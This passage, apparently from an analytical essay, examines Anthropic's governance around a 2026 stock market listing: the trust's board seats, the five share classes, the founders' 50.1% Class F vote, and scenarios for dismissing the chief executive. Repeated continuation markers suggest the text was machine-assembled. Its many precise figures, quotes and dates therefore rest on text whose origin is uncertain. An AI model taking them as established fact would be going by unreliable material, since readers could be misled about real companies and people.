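| Mythos, April | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | Three of six, then four of seven from 14 April |
| Partial halt, July and August | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar until August, Bernanke from 9 July | Three of six |

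The trust's directors could have outvoted the others only for a few weeks in April and May, and Anthropic had presumably settled most of its plans for Mythos before then.

However, the board presumably approved version 3.2 of the policy around this time. The version took effect on 29 April, 15 days after the trust's directors became a majority, and all three of its changes strengthened the trust. This is the clearest sign of the trustees' influence in the period. The February rewrite had just removed the trustees' advance view of new models, and regular briefings were an obvious way to regain some of it.

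The evidence is still circumstantial. Anthropic said it issued version 3.1 in early April because readers had found parts of the February text unclear, but it gave no such explanation for version 3.2. The trustees or their directors may have asked for the changes in 3.2, but the founders may equally have offered them, perhaps to answer critics of the rewrite or to make the company's governance look stronger before its listing. In that case the changes would show that the founders wanted a stronger trust. That is welcome, but it would not show that the trust had obtained something the founders were reluctant to give.

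The other cases support the defence less. The Pentagon dispute shows that Anthropic would accept a serious commercial risk to keep its restrictions, and the summer halt shows that it would interrupt its own work, but neither shows that it feared the trustees' reaction. Consultation had its best chance to make a difference during the policy rewrite, and it may have led to the veto over marginal risk. But the people who wrote the new policy could also have devised the veto themselves, since they knew that arguments about competitors were the easiest part of the policy to abuse.

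Since 29 April, the trustees have been able to act publicly by requesting an outside review, which the reviewers will publish. They can do this without removing a director or accusing anyone of bad faith, and Anthropic has promised to carry out any such request. No source reports that they had made one by the autumn.

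## September to November 2026: the stock market listing and the founders' new votes

In September 2026, less than five months after the trustees gained the right to request outside reviews, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a structure for the listed company that gave the founders more power. Before the listing, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats alone. Once trading began on 19 November, it could fill only three alone and needed a board committee's consent to fill the fourth. The founders had never had special votes, but they now held a majority of the votes on almost every matter put to stockholders, apart from the election of the trust's directors.

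The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that Anthropic wanted to give its founders extra votes, partly to protect them from pressure by outside stockholders. The company then asked stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October.

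Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, or about $93.5 billion in total. The company received $91.6 billion, and existing stockholders who sold 23,648,646 shares received the rest. Financial Express lists a sale of 3,378,378 shares for each of the seven founders, which adds up to exactly that number, so the founders were evidently the only existing stockholders who sold. Each sold about 1.4% of their holding for about $280 million before fees.

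### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | General stockholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |
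| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share carries a fixed proportion of the votes. The founders' percentages imply about 7.4 billion Class A shares, each with one vote, so the Class F share carries slightly more than 7.4 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes. New stock can therefore dilute everyone's ordinary holdings, including the founders', but not the founders' joint majority.

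The shares investors bought in the offering make up about 15% of Class A and so carry roughly 7.6% of the general vote. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Class N stock keeps Anthropic's large suppliers out of these votes. Alongside the public offering, and at the same price, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N stock to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. These companies can still influence Anthropic because it needs their chips and data centres, but they can't vote out its directors. If one of them sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares generally become Class A and gain votes.

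Lichtenberg reports that the company's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million shares of this class, roughly 5% of all Anthropic stock. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The shares will give whoever directs the fund money to give away, but no extra votes at Anthropic.

### How the founders cast their votes

Founder LLC has seven members, each with one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four can decide most questions, though some need a larger majority. Dario and Daniela Amodei therefore need the support of two other founders. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder.

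The founders also vote their own Class A shares as they please. These shares give each founder 1.6% of the total vote, or 11.2% for all seven. The Class F share brings their combined vote to 61.3%, though they own only about a tenth of the company's stock.

If four founders favour a proposal and the other three founders and all other stockholders oppose it, the four win by 56.5% to 43.5%. They control the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote and have another 6.4% of their own.

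Public investors have a real say only if the founders can't form a majority. Founder LLC then generally has to split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders, provided enough of them take part, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If three founders supported a merger, three opposed it and one abstained, a 60–40 vote among Class A holders would become 60–40 overall. The founders hold only about 22% of Class A, so outside investors would probably decide the outcome.

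All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, but they will not lose control by doing so. Lichtenberg notes that each can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98%. They may also keep the votes on some donated stock. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares owned by donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving.

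This separation of votes from wealth has one advantage for safety, because a founder who has given away most of their stock has less to gain personally from a risky but profitable release. But the charities that receive the stock would still benefit from a higher share price, and a founder who cares about them might find that a more respectable reason to go ahead than personal gain.

### The seventh director

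Reuters reported in The Straits Times in September that the trust would elect four directors, and that the Class A and Class F holders would elect Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person, not yet named. Anthropic wrote on the cover of the prospectus that the trust "generally" has the authority to fill a majority of the seats. Zvi Mowshowitz described one of the trust's four directors as "trickier" in thezvi. The Associated Press explained in November that the trust elects three directors directly, while the seventh director needs the consent of a board committee that the founders expect to control.

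The most likely reading is that the trust proposes a person for its fourth seat and the committee can refuse.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Seats the trust fills alone | Four | Three |
| Seats the trust fills with a committee's consent | None | One |
| Seats elected by common stockholders | Two | Three, with the founders holding most of the votes |
| Seats elected by preferred stockholders | One | None |

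Outside investors lost the only seat they could fill themselves, which Yasmin Razavi held for the preferred stockholders. The founders' majority now fills all three seats outside the trust's control. Investors therefore lost more than the trust did, but the trust can no longer form a board majority without anyone else's approval.

The founders' power to refuse candidates for the seventh seat is weaker than a power to appoint, because they can't put an ally there unless the trustees propose one. But they can turn down candidates until they get one they like, and they lose little by waiting. While the seat is empty, each side has three directors and neither can outvote the other. Management can carry on with its plans during a deadlock, because the trust's directors need a majority to stop them.

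The trustees also have no obvious way around the committee. Boards normally appoint their own committees, so four directors could ordinarily change who sits on this one, but the trust needs the committee's consent to get its fourth director.

The trustees' best tactic may be to propose someone the founders would be embarrassed to refuse, such as a respected AI safety researcher with no stake in a competitor. Such a researcher would also bring knowledge that the trust's three directors lack. If the committee turned the researcher down, the trustees could say so publicly, assuming the trust agreement lets them.

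Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, reportedly thought that Anthropic had weakened the trust without fundamentally changing it. That is fair if the trust's main purpose is to keep outside investors from choosing most of the board, since they still can't. But the change looks fundamental if the trust is also meant to restrain the founders, because they can now reject the director who would decide a close vote against them.

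The trust may have agreed to this. In 2024, on Zach Stein-Perlman's reading, at least 75% of the board had to approve changes to the terms of the Class T stock. If the same rule applied in autumn 2026, five of the six directors had to vote for the change, including at least two of Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, whom the trust had elected. The trustees could have replaced any director who planned to vote for terms they opposed. They may have thought the new terms reasonable, or accepted them in return for something else, but none has explained publicly.

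### A vote to dismiss the chief executive

The trust still can't dismiss Dario Amodei itself. The board can, and after the listing the result would probably depend on the seventh director.

Suppose Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan want to dismiss him over a release they consider dangerous, and Daniela Amodei and the third director elected by the founders' votes oppose them. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion passes only if a majority of the directors present vote for it.

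| Seventh seat | Dario Amodei | Votes for and against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to dismiss him | Votes against | 4–3 | Dismissed |
| Votes to keep him | Leaves the meeting | 3–3 | Stays |
| Empty | Votes against | 3–3 | Stays |
| Empty | Leaves the meeting | 3–2 | Dismissed |

The trust's three directors could do better with an empty seat than with a seventh director who supported Amodei, the chief executive, but only if Amodei left the meeting, and he would have good reason to stay. His allies could also stay away, which would leave too few directors for a valid meeting under the default attendance rule.

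The prospectus describes the trust's general authority as covering both the election and removal of directors. If that authority extends to the seventh seat, the trustees could remove a director who keeps siding with management, but they would need the committee's consent for a replacement.

A seventh director whom the founders accepted wouldn't necessarily protect them. The committee consents when the director joins, and the director may learn something alarming a year later. A director with a good reputation outside Anthropic might also have more to lose by ignoring a danger than by angering the founders.

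It is unclear whether the chief executive's extra vote in a tie survived the listing. In October, loops described the vote from the charter then in force, but expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the offering closed. Reports on the final terms don't mention the vote. If it survived, his conflict of interest would stop him from using it to keep his job, but he could use it to settle other disputes while the seventh seat was empty.

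Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board. The founders' votes largely decide who holds his seat, and the trust has no vote on it. He would probably also keep his vote in Founder LLC. The Straits Times lists quitting, dying, selling too many shares and "cause" as grounds for removing a member. A disagreement about a model's safety might not count as cause, so his successor could report to a board on which he still sat.

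The other founders have a more effective way to restrain Dario Amodei. Four of them could use the Class F share to replace both Amodeis as directors when their seats came up for election. If the new directors agreed with the trust's three, the board could then dismiss him as chief executive without the seventh director's vote. This is a real check, and it is technically informed because several of the founders are researchers. But it depends on the founders acting against colleagues they have stayed with since leaving OpenAI, and some of them have known one another for more than a decade.

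### Overruling the trust after the listing

Mowshowitz reported in thezvi that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The employees almost certainly take part through Class E, which gives them votes on limited matters and no share of the profits. According to Mowshowitz, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

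Suppose one engineer has pledged 10,000 shares, a second 1,000 and a third none. The first would have about ten times as many Class E votes as the second, and the third would have few or none, even if all three owned the same amount of stock and cared equally about what happens to the trust.

The size of the vote needed has not been reported, nor has exactly what the founders and employees could do with it. "Overrule" could mean ending the trust's right to elect directors, or something narrower, such as changing how it chooses trustees. The difference matters because the trustees could recover from losing one dispute but not from losing their stock. The prospectus's cover refers only to "certain limited matters".

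The old override could not have continued unchanged, because one of its two routes depended on the votes of preferred stockholders and none of the five share classes at the listing is preferred stock. The other route required 85% of all voting stock. If Anthropic had kept that threshold and counted the Class F votes towards it, the founders would have held 61.3% and needed about three-fifths of everyone else's votes. Public investors could then have had a large say in the trust's future.

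If Mowshowitz's summary is right, the employees now have that say instead. This fits the trust's purpose better in one respect, because stockholders who want faster growth can't vote to remove an obstacle to it. Presumably, people who have promised much of their stock to charity also care more than the average investor about effects that don't show up in the share price.

But the employees work for the people the trust might want to restrain. They could support a dismissed chief executive by joining the founders in a formal vote against the trust, without having to make threats as OpenAI's staff did when they helped to bring Sam Altman back. They would also have a financial reason to act if they thought the dispute would reduce the value of their stock and planned gifts.

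Employees might equally refuse. The Anthropic employee who defended the trust online in 2025 was prepared to resign if the company abolished it without a good replacement, and like-minded colleagues could now vote against abolition. If the founders needed 90% of the Class E votes to abolish the trust, a fairly small group could stop them, but if they needed only a bare majority, the support of the employees most loyal to management might be enough.

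The trust agreement would probably answer most of these questions. Although loops had hoped Anthropic would publish it during the listing, no source shows that it did. Most of the investors who bought the $93.5 billion of stock had therefore probably never seen the agreement, on which Anthropic's board majority partly depends.

### A controlled company

Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from some of its governance rules, on the theory that a company with a controlling stockholder doesn't need all the protections designed for companies with widely held stock. Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC's report.

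One of the rules Anthropic is exempt from requires an independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. The Standard reports that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is Anthropic's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. The exemption exists because of the trust's power over the board, so that power helped one of the founders the trust might need to restrain.

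The trust needs a committee's consent to choose the seventh director, but no report identifies the committee. It may be the nominating committee, which would fit that committee's job. Daniela Amodei is a member, which would help to explain why the founders expect to control it. If it is the nominating committee, she will have a say in who casts the deciding vote on her brother's future.

This may be proper, since founders often help recruit directors and she knows better than most people what the job involves. But Nasdaq's usual rule exists because directors who owe their seats to an executive may hesitate to challenge that executive.

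The trust's directors could also raise concerns through their other posts. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director, whose usual role is to speak for the directors outside management. If Liddell and Narasimhan thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could report this to the full board with more authority than two directors speaking for themselves. Whether their committee can delay a release is not public. If it can't, they would need two more votes on the board, and Hastings could supply only one.

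### When the founders' votes end

Unlike the Class T share, which has no fixed end, the Class F share can end. According to Libnanews, if fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The founders would therefore keep their majority for about a year and a half after their number fell below three. The share can also end if Founder LLC is dissolved.

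When only three founders remain, two could apparently direct 50.1% of the vote, since decisions normally need just a majority of the members. The arrangement may also outlast the founders' careers, since it begins to end when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain, according to The Straits Times. If the founders can choose successors freely, they could keep the Class F share in use for decades. The report does not explain who can be a successor or who chooses them.

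Mowshowitz reports that Class E ends when Class F does, so employees would lose their special votes too. Class A holders would then elect the three directors outside the trust's control and decide general stockholder matters. The trust would keep its right to elect directors as long as the Class T share remained in place.

This would leave the trust with more influence over the board than anyone else. At present, resistance to the trust is most likely to come from the founders, but after them it would come mainly from public investors, who will have bought the stock for many different reasons and might support a takeover at a good price.

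Anthropic has prepared for this with a staggered board. The Standard reports that once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving for three years. With seven directors, only two or three seats would come up for election in any year, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors elected by Class A holders at one meeting. Many companies once used staggered boards to slow takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually.

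The same arrangement could weaken the trust if Anthropic drafted it carelessly. Unless the charter preserves the trustees' right to remove directors without cause, Delaware's default rule for staggered boards might make them wait up to three years to replace a director they had lost confidence in.

Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone who did not share its mission obtained the Class T stock. According to The Standard, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trust, because the directors' duty to balance competing interests leaves them so much freedom.

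### Protection from investors

Anthropic defends the founders' votes by saying that the seven are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that public markets might otherwise push the company away from that mission. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably ask investors for patience during its first years as a listed company while it spends billions. Impatient investors often campaign for new directors or a sale, and the founders can now defeat either campaign in a stockholder vote.

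The company can point to money it has already given up. It has restricted the Mythos preview. The Straits Times reports that it has also chosen not to develop image and video generators, which it thought could have sold well, to save computing power for research and safety. A large investor might have objected to that choice. But focusing on fewer products can also be good business, so the choice is better evidence that the founders have a plan than that they would accept a heavy loss for safety.

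Founder control is no longer unusual. Of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell slightly behind. This should reassure Anthropic's investors a little, though the difference may arise because founders of unusually promising companies find it easier to demand extra votes. The figures don't measure whether founders with secure control make safer products.

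Anthropic's version spreads control more widely than most. Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk has concentrated power at SpaceX, whereas Dario Amodei has to persuade at least three colleagues. Seven founders can catch mistakes that one person would miss, but they share a history, a large fortune in the same stock and a belief that Anthropic should be at the frontier of AI, so they may all make the same mistake.

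Together, the founders' votes and the trust are a good defense against an outside buyer, who would have to win over two groups with different interests. A sale of the whole company would normally need approval from both the board and the stockholders. The founders could block it in the stockholder vote, and the trust's three directors could block it on the board if the seventh director joined them.

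The protection is much weaker if the founders themselves want the sale, or want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The founders already have the stockholder votes for a sale, and their three directors need only the seventh director's vote for the board to approve it. A release would not normally need a stockholder vote.

In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News. The company was warning investors that it might put its mission ahead of their returns. But stockholders sometimes want more caution than management does. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Stockholders with similar worries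 about Anthropic's models would have to persuade four of its founders.
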